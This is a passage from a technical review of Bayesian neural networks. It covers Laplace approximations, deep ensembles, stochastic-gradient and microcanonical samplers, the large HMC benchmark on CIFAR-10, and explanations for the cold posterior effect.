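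- A low-rank approximation keeps only the directions with the largest curvature. All others get variance $1/\lambda$, as if the data had no bearing on them, which overstates the uncertainty wherever the discarded curvature is comparable to λ or larger.
- A last-layer approximation fixes all the earlier weights. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 weights including biases, and the full matrix has 26 million entries.

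*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) samples only along the high-curvature directions, around a short path of low-loss networks that starts at the MAP estimate. The method adds a prior precision fitted for the summed loss to the curvature of the mean loss. For example, with 50,000 images, a summed curvature of 10,000 and λ = 25, the correct posterior precision is 10,025, but adding λ to the mean-loss curvature of 0.2 gives 25.2. David acknowledges the mismatch and corrects the spread of the samples with a multiplier tuned on validation data, so the result is no longer the Laplace approximation for the stated prior.

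#### Linearised prediction

There are two ways to turn the Gaussian over weights into predictions. One is to sample weight vectors and run the network with each. The other replaces the network by its linear approximation around the MAP estimate:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w_{\text{MAP}})+J(x)\,(w-w_{\text{MAP}})$$

The output then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x;w_{\text{MAP}})$ and covariance $J(x)(G+\lambda I)^{-1}J(x)^\top$. With the noise added, the four-point example gives the same predictive variance as before. For classification, the Gaussian is over the scores before they become probabilities, so the probabilities must still be averaged over it, but this needs no further passes through the network.

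Sampling weights from the Gaussian posterior and running them through the original network can give much worse predictions than the linear approximation. Take a network whose output is the product $ab$ of two weights, with one target of 1, noise variance 1 and λ = 0.01. The MAP estimate is close to $a=b=1$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same small amount barely changes the product, so the Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is zero and the prior alone sets the standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$. A draw one standard deviation away in that direction has $a$ near 8 and $b$ near −6, so the network outputs about −49, while the linearised model still predicts about 1. The true posterior follows the curve $ab=1$, which a Gaussian can't do.

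Weber and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they fitted a small network to noisy points on a sine curve. With the full curvature matrix and λ chosen from a grid by marginal likelihood, the NLL was 0.85 with linearised predictions and 4.30 with sampled ones. A larger λ shrinks the Gaussian into the region where the quadratic approximation holds. A particular λ may therefore work best with sampled predictions because it reduces the approximation error, not because it gives a better prior for the weights.

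The Laplace approximation needs no extra training. Computing the curvature matrix usually takes one to a few passes over the data, depending on the approximation. The same matrix can also be used to estimate the marginal likelihood.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, the simplest method to implement, trains $M$ networks from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities. Training and prediction each take $M$ times as long as for one network. The prior precision appears only as the weight decay of each member. The spread between members comes from the random starts and the order of the batches, not from the prior precision.

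Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian inference is disputed. The argument in favour is that their predictions can be closer to the Bayesian answer than those of a standard Bayesian approximation. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each method's predicted class probabilities and those of HMC, their reference for the Bayesian answer. The distance was 0.115 for a deep ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.136 for variational inference, compared with 0.074 between one HMC chain and the other two. One plausible reason the ensemble came closer than variational inference is that its members end up in different low-loss regions, while a single Gaussian covers only one.

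The argument against treating a deep ensemble as a posterior approximation is that nothing makes its members follow the posterior. In the four-point example, every member converges to 1.6, so the ensemble has zero variance however many members it has, while the posterior variance is 0.2. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to the distribution of the optimiser's end points, which need not be the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer object that deep ensembles approximate the posterior validly only in special cases, and that they lack principled weights for their members and any uncertainty around each one. Deep ensembles often give predictions similar to Bayesian ones, but this is not guaranteed.

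#### Ensembles with randomised priors

A small change makes the link exact for linear models with Gaussian noise. For each member, draw a random weight vector $a$ from the prior, add fresh noise ε to every target, and penalise the distance from $a$ instead of from zero. In the four-point example, each member then minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{n=1}^{4}(y_n+\varepsilon_n-w)^2+\frac12(w-a)^2$$

and the solution is

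$$w=\frac{8+\sum_n\varepsilon_n+a}{5}$$

The four noise terms and $a$ each have variance 1, so $w$ has mean 1.6 and variance 5/25 = 0.2. Every member is an exact draw from the posterior.

Pearce and colleagues call their version an anchored ensemble. It keeps the targets fixed and randomizes only $a$. They prove that this also recovers a Gaussian posterior exactly if $a$ has a suitably larger variance than the prior. In this example, the variance of $a$ would have to be 5. But the right variance depends on the shape of the likelihood, which is unknown for a network, so in practice they draw $a$ from the prior itself. The mean is still correct but the variance is too small, 0.04 instead of 0.2.

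For a direction with curvature $c$, the true variance is $1/(c+\lambda)$ and the anchored ensemble's is $\lambda/(c+\lambda)^2$. With λ = 25, both are 0.04 when $c=0$, but when $c=75$ the true variance is 0.01 and the ensemble's is 0.0025. The method is accurate for directions that the data constrain little, which produce the uncertainty far from the data. λ sets both the strength of the penalty and the spread of the anchors, so it directly affects how much the members disagree, unlike in an ordinary ensemble. Pearce and colleagues argue that the conditions for exact recovery partly hold in neural networks, but their proofs assume Gaussian likelihoods over the weights.

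### Sampling from a trained starting point

Several recent methods train an ensemble first and then start a sampling chain from each member, which avoids a long search for a region where the posterior has appreciable mass. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) does this with a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed. The gradient of the log posterior, including the prior's λ$w$ term, changes only the direction of movement, and a little noise gradually removes the dependence on the earlier path. The number of gradient evaluations is fixed in advance, whereas in NUTS, a popular self-tuning form of HMC, it varies and can be very high.

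That sampler needs gradients over the full data set. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) study whether noise from small-batch gradients can replace the injected noise. SGLD without injected noise settles near the MAP estimate, but the microcanonical sampler keeps moving because its speed is constant. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, batch noise leaves the sampled distribution correct if it is equally strong in all directions, but in general distorts it otherwise. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test problem, the squared bias was 0.003 with equal noise and 0.502 with strongly correlated noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the bias under correlated noise to 0.055.

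Even with the rescaling, the sampler diverged on a larger network, an image classifier with 428,000 parameters. Sommer and colleagues therefore monitor the energy, which would stay constant if the motion were simulated exactly. If a step changes the energy by an unusually large amount, they undo the step and reset the momentum, and they adjust the step size by 2% at a time. With these additions, the method ran on networks of up to 22 million parameters. However, the rejection rule is a heuristic, and unlike the HMC acceptance step, it does not guarantee that the samples follow the correct distribution.

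Sommer and Rügamer accept the error from a finite step size because, they argue, an exact acceptance step rejects nearly every proposal in high dimensions, and the starting point and the small number of samples usually cause larger errors. A MAP estimate has much smaller weights than a typical posterior sample, so a short chain started there may not have time to reach the spread that the prior implies in directions the data don't determine. Its samples would then depend less on λ than the true posterior does.

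Prediction may now take longer than sampling. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They recommend storing the samples on disk and compressing them into a smaller set. For an 11-million-parameter network, 1,000 samples take about 45 gigabytes. For large language models, they suggest sampling only a small part of the weights, such as a low-rank update to a fixed pretrained model.

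### Using the initialisation as the prior

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) drops the KL term and minimises only the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$, starting with $q$ equal to the prior. With more weights than examples, many distributions minimise this loss equally well, including one with zero width at a single well-fitting weight vector. The optimiser's path determines which one training reaches, so the widths need not shrink to zero.

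For linear models, Wenger and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends at the minimiser closest to the starting distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single weight, the square of this distance is

$$W_2^2=m^2+\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)^2$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when σ goes to zero, so the uncertainty can vanish completely at the training points.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one data point, with inputs 1 and 0 and a target of 2. With λ = 1 and noise variance 1, the Bayesian posterior gives the first weight a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and leaves the second at its prior. Training without the KL term gives the first weight a mean of 2 and zero variance. The second weight receives no gradient, so it also keeps its prior variance of 1. If λ were 100, the Bayesian mean of the first weight would fall to 0.02, but training without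 the KL term would still give 2. Without the KL term, the prior precision therefore affects only the spread in directions that the data don't determine.

The result has the same distribution as an ensemble of linear models that start from prior draws and train independently, but requires only one training run. In deep-network experiments, Wenger and colleagues gave only the first and last layers a distribution over weights, which added as little as 10% to memory use and left training time similar. Training sometimes needed a lower learning rate and slightly more epochs. The proofs do not cover deep networks, where the starting distribution can also affect directions that the data do determine. In these networks, λ acts as the prior together with other settings, including the learning rate and the scaling of each layer.

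## Does averaging over the posterior predict better than a single trained network?

In most published comparisons, averaging over the posterior predicts better than a single trained network. But averaging almost any group of networks that disagree with each other also beats using one of them, so it is harder to tell whether drawing the networks from the posterior matters. The closest thing to a direct test is a large HMC experiment, because HMC samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough.

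### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment

Izmailov and colleagues studied how well an accurately computed posterior predicts, regardless of how much computation it takes. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and an LSTM-based network for film reviews, which reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains of 290 iterations, for a total of more than 60 million passes through the data.

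| Method on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy (%) | Same top class as HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| SGLD with momentum, cyclical learning rate and rescaled steps | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical learning rate | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 |

The last figure for HMC compares one chain with the other two. HMC also had the best NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Its ECE was no better than that of the other averaging methods, and only SGD's was clearly worse. On CIFAR-10, SGD was very overconfident, while the other methods were slightly underconfident.

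On five small regression data sets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, HMC usually beat the alternatives, often by a wide margin. On the Boston house prices data, two Bayesian approximations that need less computation had a slightly lower error than HMC but a much worse negative log-likelihood.

SGD reached only 83.4% because every method trained without data augmentation and on just 40,960 images. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), a single larger network trained with augmentation reached 93.8%. The HMC experiment compares inference methods under the same training conditions, but it doesn't show that someone who wants an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier should prefer sampling to augmentation.

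The gain in spotting unfamiliar inputs was small. On the house-number photographs, HMC and the deep ensemble were both far behind the two methods designed for the task. With unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, a harder test, the same score was 0.857 for HMC, 0.853 for the deep ensemble, and 0.858 and 0.882 for the two specialised methods. All these results are for clean test images, and HMC did much worse on corrupted ones.

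### What the convergence checks can detect

HMC is guaranteed to sample from the posterior only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, so the results depend on whether three chains of 290 iterations were long enough. Several checks came out well. When variances within and across chains were compared, 91% of the predicted probabilities passed on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Accuracy and NLL stopped improving after about 50 discarded iterations on CIFAR-10 and showed no trend on the film reviews. For the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one.

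The chains still did not produce identical predictions. One chain and the other two chose different classes for 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

A more basic limit is that all these checks compare chains with one another, or with themselves at a later time, so they would look just as good if every chain missed the same region of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this, and Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have since questioned whether the chains fully explored the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer add that later work on the same kinds of models places much more emphasis on running many chains in parallel. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue of samplers in general that staying in one region need not be a problem. The experiment is strong evidence about the average over the 720 weight vectors that these chains found, but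 it is less certain how closely that average matches the exact posterior average.

### Averaging helps even without the posterior

Suppose that $S$ networks give the correct class of some test example the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_S$. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function,

$$-\log\left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s\right)\le\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(-\log p_s)$$

The left side is the NLL of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average NLL of the individual networks. If two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their NLLs are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31, but the NLL of the averaged prediction is only 0.69. The inequality holds for any networks, whether they come from a posterior or from 50 random starts. It doesn't guarantee that the averaged prediction beats the best of those networks or a separately tuned single network.

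This is how HMC could beat SGD on CIFAR-10 even though its individual samples were worse than the SGD solution. It also means that beating a single network is no evidence of accurate inference, which has to be judged by comparing different kinds of averages.

In the HMC experiment, methods whose predictions were closer to the HMC reference were not reliably more accurate. The deep ensemble and three of the SGLD variants were about equally far from HMC in their predicted probabilities (between 0.109 and 0.115 on the 0-to-1 scale), but their accuracies ranged from 87.5% to 89.4%. The variant closest to HMC, at 0.099, did match HMC's accuracy.

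In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues found that moderate sampling error barely worsened the predictions, but large error made them much worse. They ran HMC for 50 iterations without its acceptance step, so errors from the finite step size accumulated. Increasing the step size tenfold, which cuts the computation to a tenth, raised the NLL on CIFAR-10 only from 0.331 to 0.341. With the acceptance step, HMC would have rejected almost four fifths of the proposals at that step size. A fiftyfold increase raised the NLL to 0.895.

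Sommer and colleagues made a comparison that isolates the sampler better. On small regression problems, they started ten chains per method from trained networks and gave every method the same number of passes through the data. The score is the average log density of the test targets, so higher is better:

| Sampler | Airfoil | Bike sharing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD with momentum | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.06 |
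| Microcanonical, small batches, rescaled | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2.02 |
| Microcanonical, full data set | 0.67 | 0.23 | 2.20 |

All three rows average over ten chains, so the differences come from how the samplers move. A better sampler can improve predictions a lot, at least for a small network with three hidden layers.

In the HMC experiment, methods that used far less computation than HMC achieved much of its gain in accuracy over SGD. Variational inference used 1.6 times as many training epochs as SGD and closed about half of the 6.2-point gap between SGD and HMC. The deep ensemble used 50 times as many epochs as SGD and closed four fifths of the gap. If the SGLD figure is for a single chain of 10,000 epochs, as seems likely, SGLD closed 95% of the gap with 20 times as many epochs as SGD. HMC used more than 100,000 times as many epochs as SGD to gain the full 6.2 points.

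### Samplers on larger networks

Since 2024, researchers have run samplers on networks with tens of millions of weights. Sommer and colleagues tested their small-batch microcanonical sampler, pSMILE, on ResNet-18 and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights. The transformer classified Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every method in the table averages over an ensemble:

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: NLL | Accuracy (%) | Transformer, Imagenette: NLL | Accuracy (%) |
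|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.303 | 89.95 | 0.986 | 76.88 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 0.258 | 91.40 | 0.782 | 76.38 |
| SGLD with momentum | 0.291 | 91.04 | 0.784 | 75.78 |
| pSMILE | 0.260 | 91.35 | 0.771 | 77.32 |

(The NLL here is for the averaged prediction. The paper also lists a second, higher NLL for each method, probably the average over individual networks.)

All the samplers beat the deep ensemble on NLL, but the accuracy results were mixed. On ResNet-18, the older cyclical SGLD was marginally ahead of pSMILE. On the transformer, the deep ensemble beat two of the three samplers, which were also worse at ranking their own predictions from most to least reliable. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling, list only the deep ensemble and pSMILE in their summary of these results, so it omits the cases where a sampler lost.

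Sommer and Rügamer estimate that sampling from a trained network takes about as long as training it, so a comparison at equal computation would give the deep ensemble twice as many members as the sampled one. Jordahn and colleagues found that, for a different CIFAR-10 network, going from 5 to 10 members lowered the NLL by 5% and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by 3%. The gap between the deep ensemble and pSMILE on ResNet-18 is 14%. If ResNet-18 behaves similarly and the ensembles had at least five members, doubling the deep ensemble would not close this gap.

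Sommer and Rügamer also report running times on the airfoil data for a tiny network with three 16-unit layers. A single chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to run, even though the ensemble trained in parallel on ten processor cores. However, the chain needs more computation at prediction time, with 1,000 passes through the network compared with the ensemble's 35.

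Sommer and colleagues found a similar benefit on a small language model with 10.8 million weights. pSMILE improved on the deep ensemble at every step size they tried, over four orders of magnitude. SGLD with momentum got drastically worse when the step size was badly chosen, and tuning it uses computation that could train more networks.

There is less evidence for larger models. Sommer and Rügamer list two results from other groups. The first tests a convolutional network with 73 million weights, using a sampler that Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. The sampler goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using small batches. Its NLL was 0.31, against 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging, and its calibration error was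 0.005, against 0.014. Sommer and Rügamer give the data set as CIFAR-10, but this may be wrong, because Paulin and colleagues describe experiments on images of clothes, celebrity faces and chest X-rays.

Stochastic weight averaging predicts with a single network, whose weights are the mean of those from late in training. Comparing it with posterior averaging therefore sets one network against many, and doesn't show how much of the gain an ordinary ensemble would also have given.

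The second result is for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which the researchers sampled 218 million during fine-tuning. Sampling was much better than SGD at detecting unfamiliar text, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 on the same kind of scale as the image tests above. But its loss on English text was worse, at 4.40 against 4.20. If that loss is per token, the sampled model gave the correct token about 18% less probability on geometric average.

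### Deep ensembles against ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble has one weight vector in each region it finds, and it seems natural to replace each vector with a distribution over nearby weights. Jordahn and colleagues tested this idea on image, text and molecular data, with 30 trained networks for each combination of model and data set. They added three kinds of local uncertainty after training: the last-layer Laplace approximation, the same approximation refined into a non-Gaussian shape, and SWAG, which continues SGD from the trained network at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it visits.

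The table shows the results for a mid-sized classifier on CIFAR-100, as NLL with ECE in brackets:

| Networks in ensemble | Plain deep ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 (0.066) | 0.960 (0.020) | 0.997 (0.025) |
| 2 | 0.885 (0.019) | 0.863 (0.037) | 0.884 (0.032) |
| 5 | 0.799 (0.034) | 0.802 (0.063) | 0.813 (0.064) |
| 10 | 0.770 (0.044) | 0.782 (0.073) | 0.792 (0.077) |
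| 20 | 0.755 (0.049) | 0.772 (0.079) | 0.779 (0.082) |

Modelling local uncertainty with SWAG lowers a single network's NLL by 0.06 and cuts its calibration error by more than two thirds. But adding a second network lowers the NLL by 0.14, and with five or more networks the plain ensemble is best. This pattern held for most of the models and data sets. The exceptions were mainly in the molecular data, where some Bayesian ensembles kept a marginal lead, and in networks that used dropout at prediction time, which Jordahn and colleagues attribute to better-tuned regularisation.

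#### Why local uncertainty stops helping

The most likely reason is that averaging and local uncertainty both correct overconfidence, and together they overcorrect. If two well-calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give 80% to an event whose prior probability was 50%, each one's evidence supports odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of their forecasts is 80%. Members of a neural network ensemble share most of their evidence, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction. In the table, the ECE of the SWAG ensemble rises from 0.020 to 0.079 as networks are added, which fits this explanation.

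Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Using more than 200 samples per prediction did not help, and when they fitted the members' weights to data, the weights came out almost exactly equal. Shrinking all the Gaussians, however, improved the NLL in every case but one. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the original Gaussians and the plain ensemble, although the advantage faded as the ensemble grew. Some local uncertainty may therefore be useful, but tuning the Gaussians' width on each network separately, as they did, makes them too wide for the ensemble.

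The Bayesian ensembles did stay slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For large ensembles, this came with a worse NLL on familiar ones.

#### The same comparison at equal compute

Each network in the table trained for 100 epochs and SWAG added another 100, so a SWAG ensemble should be compared with a plain ensemble of twice its size. One SWAG network did worse than two plain networks (0.960 against 0.885), five did worse than ten (0.802 against 0.770), and ten did worse than twenty (0.782 against 0.755). This comparison leaves out the search over 21 learning rates that SWAG needed for each network. SWAG predictions also took 200 passes through a network, while the plain ensembles took at most 20.

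The result was different for a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, to which SWAG added only 25. One SWAG network had an NLL of 0.146, better than the 0.161 of two plain networks, with little more than half the training. With ten members, the plain ensemble was again better, at 0.125 against 0.128 for SWAG. Adding SWAG may therefore be worthwhile when compute allows only one or two training runs but many passes per prediction.

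IVON, a variational optimiser that takes about as long as Adam, offers the most direct comparison because it needs no second training phase. On CIFAR-10 with the mid-sized classifier, one IVON network had an NLL of 0.179, against 0.222 for one ordinary network. Ensembles of five tied, and with twenty networks the ordinary ensemble had the lower NLL, 0.139 against 0.145. On the larger classifier, a single IVON network was less accurate than an ordinary one, at 92.7% against 94.7%. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that more tuning would help, though each attempt requires training from scratch.

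Plain ensembles can also use less memory than SWAG ensembles. SWAG can store up to 100 weight vectors for each member, so five SWAG members can take as much space as 500 networks. The last-layer Laplace approximation adds very little memory, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend methods like it when there is only enough memory for a few networks. Otherwise they recommend a bigger deep ensemble.

These findings are about approximations that cover a small neighbourhood or a single layer, so they don't contradict the better results from samplers. The baselines also differ. The ten-member deep ensemble of Jordahn and colleagues reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the one that Sommer and colleagues compared with pSMILE reached 90%. A weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement, so the samplers' advantage might shrink against stronger ensembles.

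### When a point estimate does as well

Averaging can only help if the networks in the average disagree. Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, include a case where they hardly do. They fitted a network with 20 weights to 500 points in the plane, with a prior precision of 1, and drew 1,000 samples from one chain of NUTS, the self-tuning form of HMC. They then took the mean of the sampled weight vectors and used it as a single network:

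| | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 1,000 samples | 93.04 | 0.1672 | 0.021 |
| One network with the mean weights | 93.04 | 0.1658 | 0.016 |

The single network did slightly better than the posterior average on both NLL and ECE. With 25 data points per weight, disagreement between the posterior samples accounted for only 5% of the predictive uncertainty. The rest came from label noise, which a single network can represent just as well.

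The example gives only limited support for MAP training, because the good point estimate was the mean of sampled weights and so required sampling first. Averaging the weights also worked only because the samples came from one chain that stayed in one region. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, but the mean of their weights generally computes a different function.

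Averaging helps only if the distribution over weights has the right spread. On handwritten digits, Zhumekenov and colleagues started from a MAP network with 47,154 weights and an NLL of 0.038, then generated weight vectors around it by repeatedly training the network on labels sampled from the network itself. One version barely moved from the MAP estimate and left the NLL at 0.038. Three others spread out more, and their averaged predictions had NLLs between 0.094 and 0.99. These samples do not come from the ordinary posterior, so the result does not test Bayesian inference, but it shows that averaging over a badly shaped distribution of weights can predict much worse than the MAP network alone.

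### Good predictions without Bayesian updating

A posterior should predict well on a fixed test set, but it should also be the same whether the data arrive all at once or in instalments. In the four-point example with λ = 1, the first two targets (1 and 2) give a posterior with mean 1 and precision 3. Using this as the prior for the other two (2 and 3) gives a mean of (3 × 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.6 and a precision of 5, the same as using all four points at once.

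Approximate methods may lack this property, because each update discards whatever the approximation can't represent. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD on artificial regression problems and real image classification. They found that these methods did not update consistently and forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence. They advise particular care when the model has to keep learning, choose its own training examples or transfer to a new task.

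## When does the Gaussian prior harm a Bayesian network?

In a Bayesian network, the prior sets the spread of every weight that the data don't determine, so a poor prior could do more damage than in MAP training. Researchers have suspected that the Gaussian prior makes predictions sensitive to λ, produces posteriors that predict badly unless sharpened, and causes failures on corrupted images. The evidence is strongest for the failures on corrupted images.

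### Sensitivity to the prior precision

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on CIFAR-10 and on the film reviews with a range of prior variances 1/λ, using one chain of 40 samples for each value. A variance that was too small regularised the network too strongly and hurt its predictions. A wide range of larger variances worked well, and setting the variance too large did less harm than setting it too small. HMC beat SGD at every variance they tried, even though they had tuned SGD's weight decay.

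One tentative explanation is that a large prior variance favours networks that make very confident predictions. A flexible network can fit the training data confidently, so the data don't rule out such networks and they make up most of the posterior. Raising the variance further barely changes probabilities that are already close to 0 or 1. The average of the sampled networks' predictions need not be overconfident, even though each network may be.

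The table illustrates this for some ambiguous inputs with two possible classes. The more likely class is correct 70% of the time, and 70% of the sampled networks favour it. The single network always favours it. The score gap is the size of the difference between the two class scores, and is the same in every network.

| Score gap | Single network: confidence | Single network: NLL | Average: confidence | Average: NLL |
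|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In MAP training, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss, and only the λ penalty limits the gap between them. The single network's NLL therefore keeps getting worse as λ falls, while the NLL of the Bayesian average levels off. The HMC paper has no matching sweep of λ for SGD, so this contrast is based on the argument above and on Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that weight decay strongly affects the calibration of single networks.

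A later experiment also found that the prior scale matters little, but it casts doubt on the explanation. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, measured the confidence of ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks drawn from the prior became more confident as the prior variance grew, while those drawn from the posterior had low confidence at every variance. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler and probably augmented images, which can lower confidence, so the two results may not conflict, but the robustness to λ is better established than the reason for it.

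### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported a more serious problem. They sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on the film reviews, both with λ = 1, and the posterior averages predicted worse than single networks trained with SGD. Lowering the posterior temperature T, which sharpens the posterior, reversed this. The improvement is called the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved greatly once T was below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat both SGD and the ordinary posterior. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

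The effect is awkward for Bayesian methods. Setting T = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, which should make predictions worse on average if the prior and likelihood describe the problem well. Earlier papers had often used low temperatures without emphasizing them, and Wenzel and colleagues found two in which the tempering began by accident. They also count the enlarged $N$ of Osawa and colleagues as tempering.

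#### What tempering does to the prior precision

Tempering the whole posterior divides its negative logarithm $U(w)$ by $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\exp\left(-\frac{U(w)}{T}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)-\frac{\lambda}{2T}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

Dividing $U$ by the temperature $T$ doesn't move its minimum, so the MAP estimate is the same at every temperature and only the spread around it changes. The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for $1/T$ copies of the data and a prior precision of $\lambda/T$.

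Some researchers temper only the likelihood:

$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)+\frac{\lambda T}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right]\right)$$

This is the same as tempering the whole posterior after replacing λ by λT. The MAP estimate does move, to the one for the weaker prior. In the four-point example with λ = 1 and T = 0.1:

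| | Mean and MAP estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1.60 | 0.200 |
| Whole posterior tempered | 1.60 | 0.020 |
| Only the likelihood tempered | 1.95 | 0.024 |

Changing λ converts one form into the other, so an experiment that varies both λ and T covers both forms. Wenzel and colleagues ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature was well below 1 at every prior variance they tried. At a variance of 0.001, the predictions were poor at every temperature. No choice of λ could replace the sharper likelihood, so a badly chosen precision alone does not explain the cold posterior effect in their experiment. The shape of the prior, the likelihood and the sampler remain possible causes.

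To test the sampler, they generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler and HMC agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. This is evidence that the sampler works for networks with ten units per layer, but not necessarily for larger ones.

#### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues took the code from Wenzel and colleagues and switched data augmentation on and off. They also tried two kinds of normalisation layer. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, as accuracy with NLL in brackets:

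| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% (0.376) | 91.1% (0.282) |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% (0.434) | 89.6% (0.317) |
| Batch | no | 86.9% (0.401) | 85.2% (0.479) |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% (0.471) | 80.8% (0.574) |

The colder posterior was about four points better with augmentation but worse without it. The film reviews had no augmentation, but the effect did not reappear on them. The same code with its default settings reached 85.5% at T = 1, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on the reviews at temperatures between 0.03 and 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

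Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) explain why augmentation would have this effect in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Sampling with random augmentation uses the geometric-mean likelihood described earlier, which counts each of an image's $K$ versions as 1/K of an example. Compared with treating all the versions as separate examples, this gives the likelihood a temperature of $K$, and setting T = 1/K cancels it. Since the versions are not independent, the appropriate temperature should lie between 1/K and 1.

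Wenzel and colleagues used mirroring and random crops after padding the image by four pixels, which gives 81 × 2 = 162 versions of each image. Undercounting could then justify temperatures down to about 0.006. Kapoor and colleagues found that T = 0.001 was best for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If their augmentation was similar, undercounting does not explain all of the cooling. The work of Nabarro and colleagues also suggests this, because the cold posterior effect remained even with their proper likelihood for augmented images.

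#### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Another explanation, which Kapoor and colleagues summarise from Aitchison, is that curators of benchmark data sets often keep an image only if several labellers agree on its class. If each of $H$ labellers independently chooses class $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, they all choose it with probability $p(y\mid x)^H$, which is a tempered likelihood with $T = 1/H$. For example, if two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, three labellers all choose the first with probability 0.729 and the second with probability 0.001. The curators discard the image with the remaining probability, 0.27. Including discarded images answers an objection from Wenzel and colleagues that the tempered class probabilities don't sum to one.

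Curation can't be the only cause of the cold posterior effect, because CIFAR-10's labels are curated whether or not the images are augmented, and the effect disappeared without augmentation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also treats curation as only a partial explanation.

Kapoor and colleagues make a broader argument about label noise. In regression, the noise variance states how far the targets may lie from the true function. The usual classification likelihood has no such setting. To see what it implies, suppose that the prior makes every set of class probabilities equally likely for a given training image. After one observed label, the expected probability of that label's class among $C$ classes is $2/(C+1)$, or 18% for ten classes. Tempering the likelihood is like observing the label 1/T times, which gives

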